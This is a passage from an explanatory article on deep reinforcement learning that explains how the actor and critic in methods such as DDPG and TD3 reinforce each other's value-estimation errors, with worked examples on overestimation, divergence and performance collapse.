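# How an actor and the critic that evaluates it compound each other's errors in deep reinforcement learning

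## Background: actors, critics and value estimates that train on themselves

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Actor-critic methods split this job between two functions, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from it. In deep reinforcement learning, both are neural networks. Actor-critic methods are used mostly for continuous control, for example of walking robots, mechanical arms, or the pump that Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated from a drinking water plant's data in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*.

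The actor and the critic both train without known correct answers. The actor learns from the critic, and the critic learns largely from its own earlier estimates of the value of actions the actor picked, so an error in one can add to the error in the other.

### One task and its vocabulary

Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a practice task from a widely used library of test environments, is small enough to hold in the head. A rod hangs from a fixed pivot, and the agent has to swing it upright and keep it there. At each time step the agent reads the *state* $s$, which consists of the position of the rod's free end and its angular velocity. It then picks an *action* $a$, here a torque anywhere between −2 and 2 newton metres. The *reward* $r$ is

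$$r=-(\text{angle}^2+0.1\,\text{velocity}^2+0.001\,\text{torque}^2)$$

with the angle in radians from upright. A motionless upright rod with no torque earns 0, the maximum. The worst possible step costs about 16.3. An episode stops after 200 steps.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. At the common setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

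The critic estimates the *Q-function* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Most tasks offer no easy check on these estimates, but in the pendulum task no reward is above 0, so no true Q-value is either, and an estimate of +50 is wrong under any policy.

### The critic's target

The Q-function of a deterministic policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

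$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the expectation averages over the environment's randomness. The value of acting now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that the expectation depends only on the environment, so the critic can learn about $\pi$ from transitions that another policy produced. This is called *off-policy* learning.

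To train a network on this equation, the algorithm takes a batch of $N$ recorded transitions and reduces the squared gap between the two sides:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(y_i-Q(s_i,a_i)\right)^2,\qquad y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q'(s'_i,\pi'(s'_i))$$

$Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor. The update treats the target $y$ as a fixed label, even though $y$ is computed with a copy of the critic being trained. This is called *bootstrapping*. Only the reward $r$ and the next state in the target come from the environment.

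Suppose the reward is −2 and the critic's copy values the next state and action at −100. Then the target is $y=-2+0.99\times(-100)=-101$. If the true value at the next step is −120, the target should have been −120.8, so the critic is learning a value that is 19.8 too high. Its loss can still fall to zero, because the loss measures how well the critic's estimates agree with one another rather than how close they are to the true values.

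### Why continuous actions call for an actor

Q-learning, the older method, has no actor. Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, and its target uses $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. This works well in video games, where the agent can score every button and pick the best. But a torque can be any real number in a range, so the agent can't score every option. Dividing the range into steps quickly produces too many actions. Lillicrap and colleagues note that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 2,187 actions. With ten settings per joint, it would have ten million. Searching the continuous range for the maximum at every step is too slow with a large network.

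Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proposed to move the policy uphill on the Q-function a little at a time, with no search for the top. Write $\phi$ for the actor's weights and $J$ for its expected return. The *deterministic policy gradient* is

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\,\nabla_\phi\pi_\phi(s)\right]$$

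The first factor is the direction in which the torque should change to raise the value, and the second is how the torque responds to the weights. Their product, averaged over states, is the direction in which to move the weights. A different policy visits different states, yet Silver and colleagues proved that the gradient needs no term for that shift.

But the theorem is about the true $Q^{\pi}$, and an agent only has its critic's estimate of it. Silver and colleagues noted that with an arbitrary approximation, the update may not follow the true gradient or even point uphill. They showed that the substitution is safe if the critic is linear in certain features of the actor and its slope fits the true slope as closely as possible. A general deep network has no such guarantee.

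The actor uses only the critic's slope with respect to the action, measured at the action it currently outputs. Overestimating every value by 50 therefore doesn't affect the actor's updates, but small errors that vary between actions can make the critic slope the wrong way.

### One training step of DDPG

Lillicrap and colleagues turned this into a deep learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (*DDPG*). It combines a deterministic actor with a replay buffer and target networks, two techniques from the deep Q-network (DQN) that played Atari games. One step runs as follows.

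1. The actor computes $\pi(s)$ for the current state. The agent adds random noise, so that it tries other torques too, and applies the result.
2. The environment returns a reward and a next state. The agent stores the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in the replay buffer.
3. The agent draws a random batch of stored transitions, 64 of them in the original experiments with low-dimensional states.
4. It computes the target $y$ for each and takes one gradient step on the critic's squared loss.
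5. It takes one gradient step on the actor. At each state in the batch it evaluates the critic's slope at the action the actor would choose *now*, whatever action the buffer holds, and shifts $\phi$ uphill.
6. It moves the target networks a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the live ones: $\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta+(1-\tau)\theta'$ for the critic's weights $\theta$, and likewise for the actor's.

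The *replay buffer* stores up to a million past transitions and discards the oldest when it is full. Most optimisation methods assume independent samples, but consecutive moments of a swing are very similar. Drawing transitions at random from a long history brings the samples closer to independence. The buffer also lets the agent learn from each transition many times. Each critic update uses both the stored action $a$, which the agent took and received a reward for, and the action $\pi'(s')$ in the target, which the agent may never have tried.

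The *target networks* are the copies $Q'$ and $\pi'$. Without them, every change to the critic would immediately change its own labels, and Lillicrap and colleagues found learning prone to divergence. At their $\tau$ of 0.001, a copy needs roughly 700 updates to close half the distance to a fixed live network. They scored performance on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a planner with full knowledge of the physics gets 1. DDPG averaged 0.95 on a pendulum task with target networks and 0.10 without them. On a running task with a cheetah-like body, it averaged 0.90 with them and −0.01 without. On an easy one-joint reaching task, they made no real difference (0.98 against 1.01). Target networks also slow the spread of new information about value.

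Two later algorithms appear often alongside DDPG. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which keeps the deterministic actor but trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target (clipped double Q-learning). TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the target action. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. SAC maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random that distribution is.

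In 2026, Shah and colleagues still counted DDPG and SAC among the widely used algorithms. The robotics method in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) takes its delayed actor updates and noisy target actions from TD3.

### Online training, offline training and the update-to-data ratio

DDPG as described trains *online*, meaning that the current actor keeps acting and adding to the buffer. In *offline* training, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never interacts with the environment. "Offline" is easy to confuse with "off-policy", which only means that the data came from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Online DDPG is also off-policy. If an online agent comes to favour a bad torque, it will sooner or later apply it, and the disappointing reward will go into the buffer. An offline agent never tries the torque, so it gets no such correction.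 *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* combines the two kinds of data, filling half of each batch from frozen demonstrations and the other half from the growing buffer.

The designer chooses how many updates an online agent makes between two such corrections. The *update-to-data (UTD) ratio* is the number of gradient updates per environment step, which much of the literature calls the "replay ratio". Shah and colleagues count it separately for the actor and the critic. DDPG has a ratio of 1 for both, while TD3 in its original experiments had 1 for the critics and 0.5 for the actor. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy algorithms stay at about 1 to avoid overfitting, while recent ones go up to around 20.

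A high update-to-data (UTD) ratio lets the agent learn more from each interaction, which matters a lot when interactions wear out a real robot. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists compounding estimation bias and severe overfitting among the drawbacks. At a ratio of 20, the two networks adjust to each other 20 times for every new piece of data, so training a high-UTD online agent partly resembles offline training. Shah and colleagues add that the balance of updates between the networks also matters, because more critic updates make the critic more accurate before the actor changes, and more actor updates make the actor greedier. Classic convergence theory assumes that the critic learns faster than the actor.

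### Maximisation bias

Even a critic whose errors average out to zero produces estimates that are too high, as soon as something picks the largest of them.

When the pendulum hangs straight down at rest, pushing left and pushing right are mirror images, so both have the same true value under the best policy, say −300. Suppose the estimate for each is off by +10 or −10, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is −290 in three cases out of four and −310 in the fourth, so it averages −295, which is 5 too high. With ten equally good actions, at least one estimate nearly always has a +10 error, and the largest averages almost exactly −290.

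van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give the general forms. If the errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 over $m$ actions of equal value, the maximum is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, a third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten. Their main theorem drops the randomness altogether. Let the estimates in a state average out to the true value, with a mean squared error of $C$. Then the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, and it makes no difference whether the errors come from noise, from a network that is too small or from too little data.

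Q-learning puts this maximum into its target. In the example, this adds an error of $0.99\times5$, or 4.95, to the value of the state just before the rod comes to rest, and most of that error then carries over to the state before it. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, overestimation does harm when it is uneven, because bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better than others. If every value were 5 too high, the ranking of the actions would stay the same and so would the policy.

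DDPG updates its actor by gradient ascent on the critic's value estimate, which slowly approximates the maximum over actions that Q-learning computes directly. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that DDPG, like Q-learning, overestimates values.

### How researchers measure overestimation

*Overestimation* is the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeds the true value of the agent's current policy, not that of the best possible policy. Researchers can't compute the true value exactly except in small tasks, so they estimate it with rollouts, running the policy many times from a given state and averaging the total discounted reward.

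The details of these comparisons vary, and they affect what a result can show. Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes, which started from states in the replay buffer and followed the current policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared estimates from throughout training with the returns of the best policy after training had ended, so the estimates need to match the returns only at the end. Fujimoto and colleagues' design is better for a policy that keeps changing. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) averaged the gap between prediction and return over every state and action in the completed episodes of an evaluation phase. Lillicrap and colleagues plotted estimates against returns and found close agreement on the pendulum and looser agreement on harder tasks.

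Episode limits can distort the comparison. The pendulum episode stops at step 200, when rewards discounted from the start still have 13% of their original weight, but a critic trained on the target above also estimates the rewards that would follow. If the rod is still swinging at that point, the rollout omits some negative rewards, so its return is higher than the true value and the comparison understates the critic's overestimation. In a task with positive rewards, the same cutoff would make an accurate critic appear to overestimate. Nagarajan and colleagues handle such episodes separately for this reason.

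Averaging a critic's errors over states can also hide the ones that matter most to an actor. If the critic's estimates are slightly too low almost everywhere and far too high for a few actions, the average error can be near zero even as the actor shifts toward those actions.

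## The loop step by step: from an overrated action to a growing error

An actor that shifts towards a few overrated actions also changes what the critic learns, because the critic's targets use its estimates at the actor's current choices. The *actor-critic loop* is the cycle in which each network's change enlarges the other's error. It runs when three conditions hold together:

1. The actor's update moves it towards actions where the critic's error is more positive.
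2. The critic's targets contain its own estimates at those actions.
3. Training on those targets raises the critic's estimates at the actions the actor moves to next, and raises them more than at the actions it leaves.

The comparison at the end of the list matters because the actor responds only to the critic's slope.

Random errors are enough to make the actor drift towards overrated actions. Let $e(s,a)=Q_\theta(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the critic's error. The slope the actor follows is then the true slope plus the slope of the error, $\nabla_a Q^\pi+\nabla_a e$. If the action moves a little way in that direction, the error changes in proportion to

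$$\|\nabla_a e\|^2+\nabla_a e\cdot\nabla_a Q^\pi$$

The first term is never negative. The second averages to zero if the errors are unrelated to the true values. So on average the actor moves towards overrated actions as well as better ones. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) call this "an adversarial search for overestimated values" in *MAD-TD*.

They also explain why targets can depend on state-action pairs missing from even a large replay buffer. A buffer can cover an old policy and a new one well and still lack the new policy's action in a state that only the old policy visited. The target for the step before that state uses the critic's estimate for this missing pair. To test such estimates, Voelcker and colleagues trained a TD3 agent to make a simulated dog walk and held back 5% of its transitions. The critic's loss was higher on the held-back transitions than on the training data,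 and higher still when they reset the simulator to the held-back states and applied the current actor's action instead of the recorded one.

### One state and one data point

Suppose a task has a single state, and every action earns a reward of 1 and leads back to that state. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the true value of every action under every policy is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. The critic has one weight $w$ and estimates $Q(a)=w(1+a)$. The data contain only the action $a=0$.

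The true Q-function equals 10 for every action. This critic can't match it everywhere, but it can be exactly right at the one action in the data, where its estimate is $w$.

From here on, let $a$ be the action the actor currently outputs. The label for the data point is $1+0.9\,w(1+a)$. If the critic fits each label completely before computing the next one, a round of training gives

$$w_{\text{new}}=1+0.9(1+a)\,w_{\text{old}}$$

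The weight stops changing when $w=1/(0.1-0.9a)$. Smaller gradient steps lead to the same resting point, only more slowly. With the actor fixed at various actions, the critic ends up here:

| Actor's action | Multiplier $0.9(1+a)$ | Final $w$ | Estimate at the actor's action | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.855 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.945 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 10 |
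| 0.1 | 0.99 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | none | grows without bound | 10 |

When the action is 0.05, for example, $w=1/0.055\approx18.2$, and the estimate at the actor's action is $18.2\times1.05\approx19.1$. The label is then $1+0.9\times19.1\approx18.2$, which equals $w$, so the training loss is zero even though the critic's estimate is nearly double the true value. Once the action reaches $1/9$ (about 0.111), the multiplier is at least 1 and a positive $w$ never settles at a finite value.

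Just below that threshold, convergence is very slow. With the actor at 0.1, the critic needs about 69 rounds to close half the distance to its final weight of 100. Anyone who watched only those rounds could easily mistake the steadily rising estimate for divergence.

Now let the actor move. The critic's slope with respect to the action is $w$, which is positive, so the actor's gradient always pushes $a$ upwards. The true slope is zero. Start with a perfect fit to the data ($w=10$, $a=0$), and in each round let the critic fit its label and then move the actor by $0.001w$:

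| Round | $w$ | Actor's action | Estimate at the actor's action | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.010 | 10.1 | 0.909 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 0.052 | 11.4 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 0.114 | 15.6 | 1.003 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 0.205 | 26.4 | 1.084 |
| 20 | 48.4 | 0.379 | 66.7 | 1.241 |

In the second round, the label is $1+0.9\times10.1=10.09$, so $w$ rises from 10 to 10.09. This raises the estimate at every action above −1, with larger increases at higher actions. The slope is now steeper, so the actor's next step is slightly longer. In round 10 the action passes 0.111, and from then on the critic would diverge even if the actor stopped moving.

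Underrated actions don't cause the same trouble. At −0.05 the critic's estimate is 6.6, well below the true value, but the slope there is still positive, so the actor soon moves away. Fujimoto and colleagues gave this asymmetry as a reason for preferring underestimation in TD3, since a policy avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread their errors. In the example, the actor doesn't stop at 0 either, because the critic's slope there is 10 instead of 0, even though its value is correct. *Error Bounds and Dynamics of Bootstrapping in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Zerouali and Tweed, 2023) showed that policy training in DDPG, TD3 and SAC depends on how well the critic estimates this slope, not on the accuracy of its values.

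The linear critic is artificial, but neural critics can extrapolate in much the same way. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a SAC agent whose critic overestimated actions outside the data. With a low weight on entropy, the actor's distribution was too narrow to sample those actions, and the agent learned the correct behaviour despite the critic's errors. With a higher weight, the actor sampled them and then drifted towards what the paper calls the critic's "runaway linear extrapolation".

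### What remains when a condition fails

If the actor stays at 0.05 throughout training, and so never moves towards overrated actions, the critic's estimate still ends up 9.1 too high. This is fixed-policy error, the error in a critic's estimates for a policy that doesn't change during training. It can be large, but the actor doesn't increase it.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prevent the actor from responding to the critic by training it only to imitate the dataset. The critic then chooses among the actor's proposals when the agent acts. To show what this prevents, they compared three actors trained on fixed data from the same initialisation. They marked out a region meant to hold 95% of an imitating actor's actions. After training, 6.8% of the imitating actor's actions fell outside it, compared with 16.8% for an actor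 trained to raise the critic's estimate while staying near the data, and 31.3% for one that imitated the data with extra weight on actions the critic favoured. For both actors trained using the critic, the critic rated the actions outside the region higher. This is good evidence that the actors drifted towards highly rated actions, but it is less clear whether the critic overrated those actions, because the comparison uses the critic's own ratings and not measured returns.

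A weaker form of the same intervention keeps the actor close to the data. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) did this by adding a term to the actor's loss that penalised distance from actions in the buffer. Divergence became much smaller but didn't disappear. The paper conjectures that overestimated actions outside the data start the divergence and that the optimiser's momentum then keeps pushing the values up.

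If the critic's targets don't use its own estimates, the actor still moves toward actions the critic overrates, but the critic's errors no longer enter its training labels. In the example, if the critic learns from complete observed returns, the label for $a=0$ is always 10. Then $w$ stays at 10 and the actor moves up by 0.01 per round. After 20 rounds it is at 0.2, where the critic's estimate is 12. The error is 2, compared with 56.7 in the full loop. The one-step method in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) has a similar effect but keeps bootstrapping. It trains a critic for the policy that collected the data, trains an actor against that critic, and stops. The new actor can still choose overrated actions, but the critic's targets never use its choices.

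The last possibility is that training on the data doesn't change the critic's estimates for the actor's actions. This happens if the formula $w(1+a)$ is replaced with a table that stores a separate number for each action. If the entry for 0.2 starts at 15 and the actor chooses 0.2, the data point gets a label of $1+0.9\times15=14.5$. The critic learns this label and then stops changing, because nothing raises the 15. The initial error spreads to the data point but doesn't grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) gives the same reason why off-policy learning with separately stored values doesn't diverge.

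### What the TD3 paper proved

Fujimoto and colleagues gave the best-known argument that actor updates produce overestimation. It compares two hypothetical updates of the same actor. One follows the critic's gradient and leads to a policy $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the gradient of the true Q-function and leads to $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Both steps have the same length. Write $\hat q(\mu)$ for the critic's average estimate at the actions that a policy $\mu$ picks, and $q(\mu)$ for the average of the true values $Q^\pi$ at the same actions. The argument is then a chain of three inequalities:

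$$\hat q(\pi_{\text{approx}})\ \ge\ \hat q(\pi_{\text{true}})\ \ge\ q(\pi_{\text{true}})\ \ge\ q(\pi_{\text{approx}})$$

Both inequalities hold because a gradient is the direction of steepest increase. Among all sufficiently small steps of a given length, the one along the critic's gradient raises the critic's estimate the most, which gives the left inequality. The step along the true Q-function's gradient raises the true Q-value the most, which gives the right one.

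The middle one is an assumption that the critic doesn't, on average, underestimate the value of the truly improved policy's actions. Together, the three imply that the critic's estimates for the actor's new actions are, on average, at least as high as their true values.

In the one-state example, the true slope is zero, so the true update has no direction to scale to a standard length. The paper's supplement covers unscaled updates under the stricter assumption that the critic's average estimate equals the true value at the current policy and for some distance along the true update. The true update in the example doesn't change the action, so the critic only has to be right at the current action. The critic is right at the start, because $w=10$ and $a=0$. One actor step leads to $a=0.01$, where the estimate is 10.1 and the true value is 10.

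The inequalities allow equality, so the result sets no minimum size for the overestimation, which may be zero if the critic's gradient points the right way. The middle assumption can also fail. Suppose the critic's estimate is 5 too low for the truly improved policy, and only 0.1 higher for the policy reached by following the critic's gradient. The critic then still underestimates the new actions. TD3 deliberately pushes its critics towards underestimation by using the lower of two estimates.

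The chain is also limited because its true value is $Q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy *before* the update. This is the return from taking the new action once and then going back to the old policy. Overestimation usually means error relative to the agent's current policy, and the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose that in the example action $a$ instead earns $1+a$, the actor starts at 0, and the critic exactly matches the true Q-function, which is now $1+a+0.9\times10=10+a$. If the actor moves to 0.1, the critic's estimate is 10.1, which is also the value of $Q^\pi$ there, so the chain holds with equality. But an agent that chooses 0.1 forever earns $1.1/0.1=11$, so the critic is 0.9 too low for the current policy. A smaller step reduces this shortfall only in proportion to its size. With a step of 0.01, the estimate is 10.01 and the new policy's value is 10.1.

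The chain also covers only a single actor update and leaves out the critic's training, so it supports only the first of the loop's three conditions. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates poor actions highly and so reinforces them at the next policy update. They warn that a small bias may grow over many updates, but they present this loop as a concern and don't derive it. A proof would have to show that the middle assumption still holds after the critic has trained on the actor's new actions.

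In the one-state example, that missing step is easy to supply. If $w$ is at least 10 and $a$ is at least 0, the next $w$ is at least $1+0.9\times10=10$. The actor then moves up by at least $0.001\times10=0.01$. By induction, the estimate at the actor's action never falls below the true value, and the action passes 0.111 within 12 rounds. This proof depends on the form of the critic and on data that never include the actor's own actions, so it provides little evidence about neural networks in general.

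### How TD errors add up

The size of the critic's error depends on how far its estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. The *temporal-difference (TD) error* is the gap between the target and the estimate:

$$\delta(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_\theta(s',a')\right]-Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy takes in $s'$. Rearranging gives $Q_\theta(s,a)=r-\delta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s',a')]$. The estimate at the next step has the same form, so Fujimoto and colleagues substitute it, then the one after it, and so on:

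$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i-\delta_i)\right]$$

The critic's estimate is the expected return minus the discounted sum of future TD errors. Subtracting the true value leaves

$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)-Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\delta_i\right]$$

The critic overestimates when the TD errors along the policy's path are mostly negative, meaning that its estimates there exceed their targets. At $\gamma=0.99$ the discount weights add up to 100, so a TD error of −1 at every step would produce an overestimate of 100.

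In the one-state example, these errors appear at the actor's own action. With the actor at 0.05 and $w$ at its final value, the TD error is zero at the data point, $a=0$. The training loss is also zero because it covers only that point. At the actor's action, the estimate is 19.09 and the target is $1+0.9\times19.09=18.18$, so the TD error is −0.91. The agent repeats this action forever, so the discounted sum of the TD errors is $-0.91/(1-0.9)=-9.1$, which accounts for the gap between the estimated value of 19.1 and the true value of 10.

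*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proved that whenever the data lack a state-action pair that the policy reaches, a value function can fit every transition in the dataset perfectly and still be wrong by any amount. The paper's smallest case has two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The only transition in the data leads from the first state to the second. A critic that values the first state at $C$ and the second at $C/\gamma$ satisfies the Bellman equation on that transition, however large $C$ is.

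They also showed that the value error depends heavily on the signs of the Bellman errors. If the average size of the Bellman error along the policy's path is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the average value error can be between about 0.5 and 100. It is small when positive and negative Bellman errors cancel and large when they all have the same sign. An actor that keeps moving to overrated actions makes cancellation less likely, because it selects for errors of one sign.

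The accumulation formula holds at every moment of training, but it doesn't predict how the TD errors will change. For a fixed policy with fixed TD errors, the total stays finite. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan, 2024) proved that the critic's error then follows a Bellman equation with TD errors in place of rewards. Each application of that equation shrinks the gap between any two guesses about the error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated application converges to a single answer.

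Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the same idea to explain what goes wrong when the policy does change. They reverse the sign, writing $\varepsilon=-\delta$, so that a positive $\varepsilon$ acts like an extra reward that exists only in the critic's estimates. If $\varepsilon$ depends on the dataset but not on the policy, a policy that maximises the critic's estimate maximises the true reward plus this false reward. Since $\varepsilon$ tends to be larger where data are scarce, each round of optimisation can move the policy further from the data, until the false reward outweighs the true one. They call this *iterative error exploitation*.

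One illustration is a grid with one good state, worth a reward of 1, and many bad states whose noisy rewards average −0.5. In a dataset of 100 trajectories, a few of the bad states look better than they are, and every round of training uses the same misleading rewards. In the run shown, the policy was best after one round of improvement, and further rounds made it worse. With data that covered the noisy states better, several rounds produced a better policy than one round did.

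If the false rewards are fixed, though, the total error can't exceed the largest of them divided by $1-\gamma$. The actor can increase the error only until it finds the largest false rewards. For the error to grow without bound, the false rewards themselves must grow, which the critic's generalisation can cause. In the one-state example, the false reward at the actor's action is $a\times w$ once the critic has settled. Moving the actor from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles $a$ but raises the false reward from 0.91 to 10, because $w$ grows as well.

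### Divergence without the loop

If the actor is frozen at 0.2 and the critic starts at $w=10$, each round multiplies the weight by 1.08 and adds 1, so it goes from 10 to 11.8, then 13.7, then 15.8. After 20 rounds it is 92, higher than the 48 it reached with a moving actor. The critic's estimates never change the actor, so the loop isn't running, yet the estimates grow without bound. Therefore, neither divergence nor the size of the estimates proves that the loop is running.

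Voelcker and colleagues give a general reason for critics that are linear in fixed features. They split the quantity that determines stability into a part that describes learning about the policies that collected the data and a part that depends on how the evaluated policy differs from them. In the example, this quantity is $0.1-0.9a$. It would be 0.1 if the actor chose the action in the data, and the mismatch adds $-0.9a$. The critic diverges when the total is negative, whether the actor reached its action by climbing the critic or started there. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) derives a corresponding eigenvalue condition for neural critics.

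Researchers knew about this kind of divergence long before deep actor-critic methods. In a 1997 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, a single weight $w$ gives two states the values $w$ and $2w$, and all rewards are zero. If training updates only the first state, $w$ changes in proportion to $(2\gamma-1)w$, so it grows whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The one-state example has the same structure, with $1+a$ in place of 2. *TD Convergence* (2023) shows that updating the first state less often relative to the second can make the two-state example converge. Van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) point out that target networks only slow its divergence.

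A small change to the value function can stop its estimates from diverging permanently. Replacing the value $w\phi$, where $\phi$ is 1 or 2, with $w(\phi+u)$ and training $u$ too made the estimates first shoot up and then converge to zero. Neural networks behaved similarly. Across many variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, value estimates often exceeded 100, the highest true value possible, and frequently passed a million. They usually came back down, and none grew without bound. Simple linear examples show that permanent divergence is possible, but they don't show how common it is in deep networks.

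The feedback loop can also run without diverging. If the actor in the one-state example is limited to actions between −0.05 and 0.05, it still climbs the critic's false slope, and the critic still trains on the inflated estimates, but the actor stops at 0.05 and the estimate levels off at 19.1. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounded cycle of this kind in Q-learning. A positive reward raises the estimate for an action in one state and, through shared features, for the same action in the next state. The maximum in the target then tends to pick that action, which raises the first estimate again.

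In their idealised case, the two estimates rise together, so each round multiplies the value by $\gamma$ and adds the reward $r$. The value therefore can't grow past $r/(1-\gamma)$. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is 10, which would be far too high if the agent could collect the reward only once. In the Atari game *Alien*, Chen and colleagues found that the action in the target matched the recorded action unusually often. This fits their account, but repeating an action is also often right in a maze game.

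The pattern of growth is a better clue than its size. The multiplier is 1.08 in every round when the actor is frozen at 0.2, but it rose from 0.9 to 1.24 in 20 rounds when the actor was moving. Real actions have limits, however, like the pendulum's 2 newton metres, and an actor that keeps increasing its action eventually reaches one. Its action and the multiplier then stay constant, just as with a frozen actor. Telling the two cases apart then requires comparing a critic whose actor keeps learning with one whose actor stays fixed on the same task.

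## Collapse and instability in DDPG and its successors

During training with DDPG and its successors, the critic may overestimate returns, its estimates may diverge, or the agent's return may collapse after a good start. The feedback loop between actor and critic can produce all of these together, but each can also occur alone. The critic can overestimate by a steady amount while the agent keeps improving. Its estimates can diverge before the return changes. The return can also fall even when the critic is accurate, for example because a slight change in the actor makes a robot trip.

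Overestimation, divergence and performance collapse each need a different measurement. Experimenters measure overestimation by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns from rollouts. No finite run can prove that estimates grow without bound, so to measure divergence they choose a limit and count the runs whose estimates cross it. Performance collapse is visible in the learning curve of a single run, but an average over many runs can hide it. The best-known experiments made only one or two of these measurements.

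### DDPG's value estimates

Lillicrap and colleagues found that estimates closely matched returns on both the pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. The match was looser on harder tasks, but the agents still learned competent policies. The comparison was made after training, so it can't show whether the estimates had overshot earlier and then recovered.

"Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning", which introduced DDPG, reports results for five copies of each agent, and the copies often performed very differently. In one task, a seven-jointed arm has to hit a ball to a target. The copies averaged 0.30 and the best scored 1.74, on a scale where a planning algorithm scores 1. In a car-racing game, some copies learned to complete a lap and others learned nothing sensible. The paper doesn't give separate value estimates for the copies that failed, so the cause could be the critic,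 poor exploration or something else.

Fujimoto and colleagues tracked DDPG's value estimates over a million training steps on two tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, one with a one-legged robot (Hopper) and one with a two-legged robot (Walker2d). On both tasks, the estimates were clearly higher than the returns from rollouts of the current policy, though the paper shows this only as curves, without numerical values. With clipped double Q-learning, the overestimation was much smaller.

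"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested two older remedies for overestimation. The first was an actor-critic version of Double DQN, which uses the current actor and the target critic to compute the critic's training targets. It overestimated about as much as DDPG because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same, and their estimates are therefore not very independent. The second remedy trained two separate actor-critic pairs, with each pair's critic supplying value estimates for the other's targets. This reduced overestimation more but did not eliminate it.

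These measurements show that DDPG overestimates while it learns, but they don't show whether overestimation makes its policies fail, as many practitioners expect. OpenAI's teaching guide *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2018) describes a common DDPG failure in which the critic begins to overestimate dramatically and the policy then breaks because it exploits the critic's errors. In *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks*, Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues (2025) mention a version in which the agent instantly forgets its policy in the middle of training. They took this from earlier work and didn't test it.

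### Two DDPG implementations

Fujimoto and colleagues ran two implementations of DDPG, one from OpenAI's Baselines code library and one they had re-tuned. Neither included the changes that define TD3. On HalfCheetah, where a flat two-legged body has to run, the highest average return was 3,306 for the Baselines version and 8,577 for the re-tuned one.

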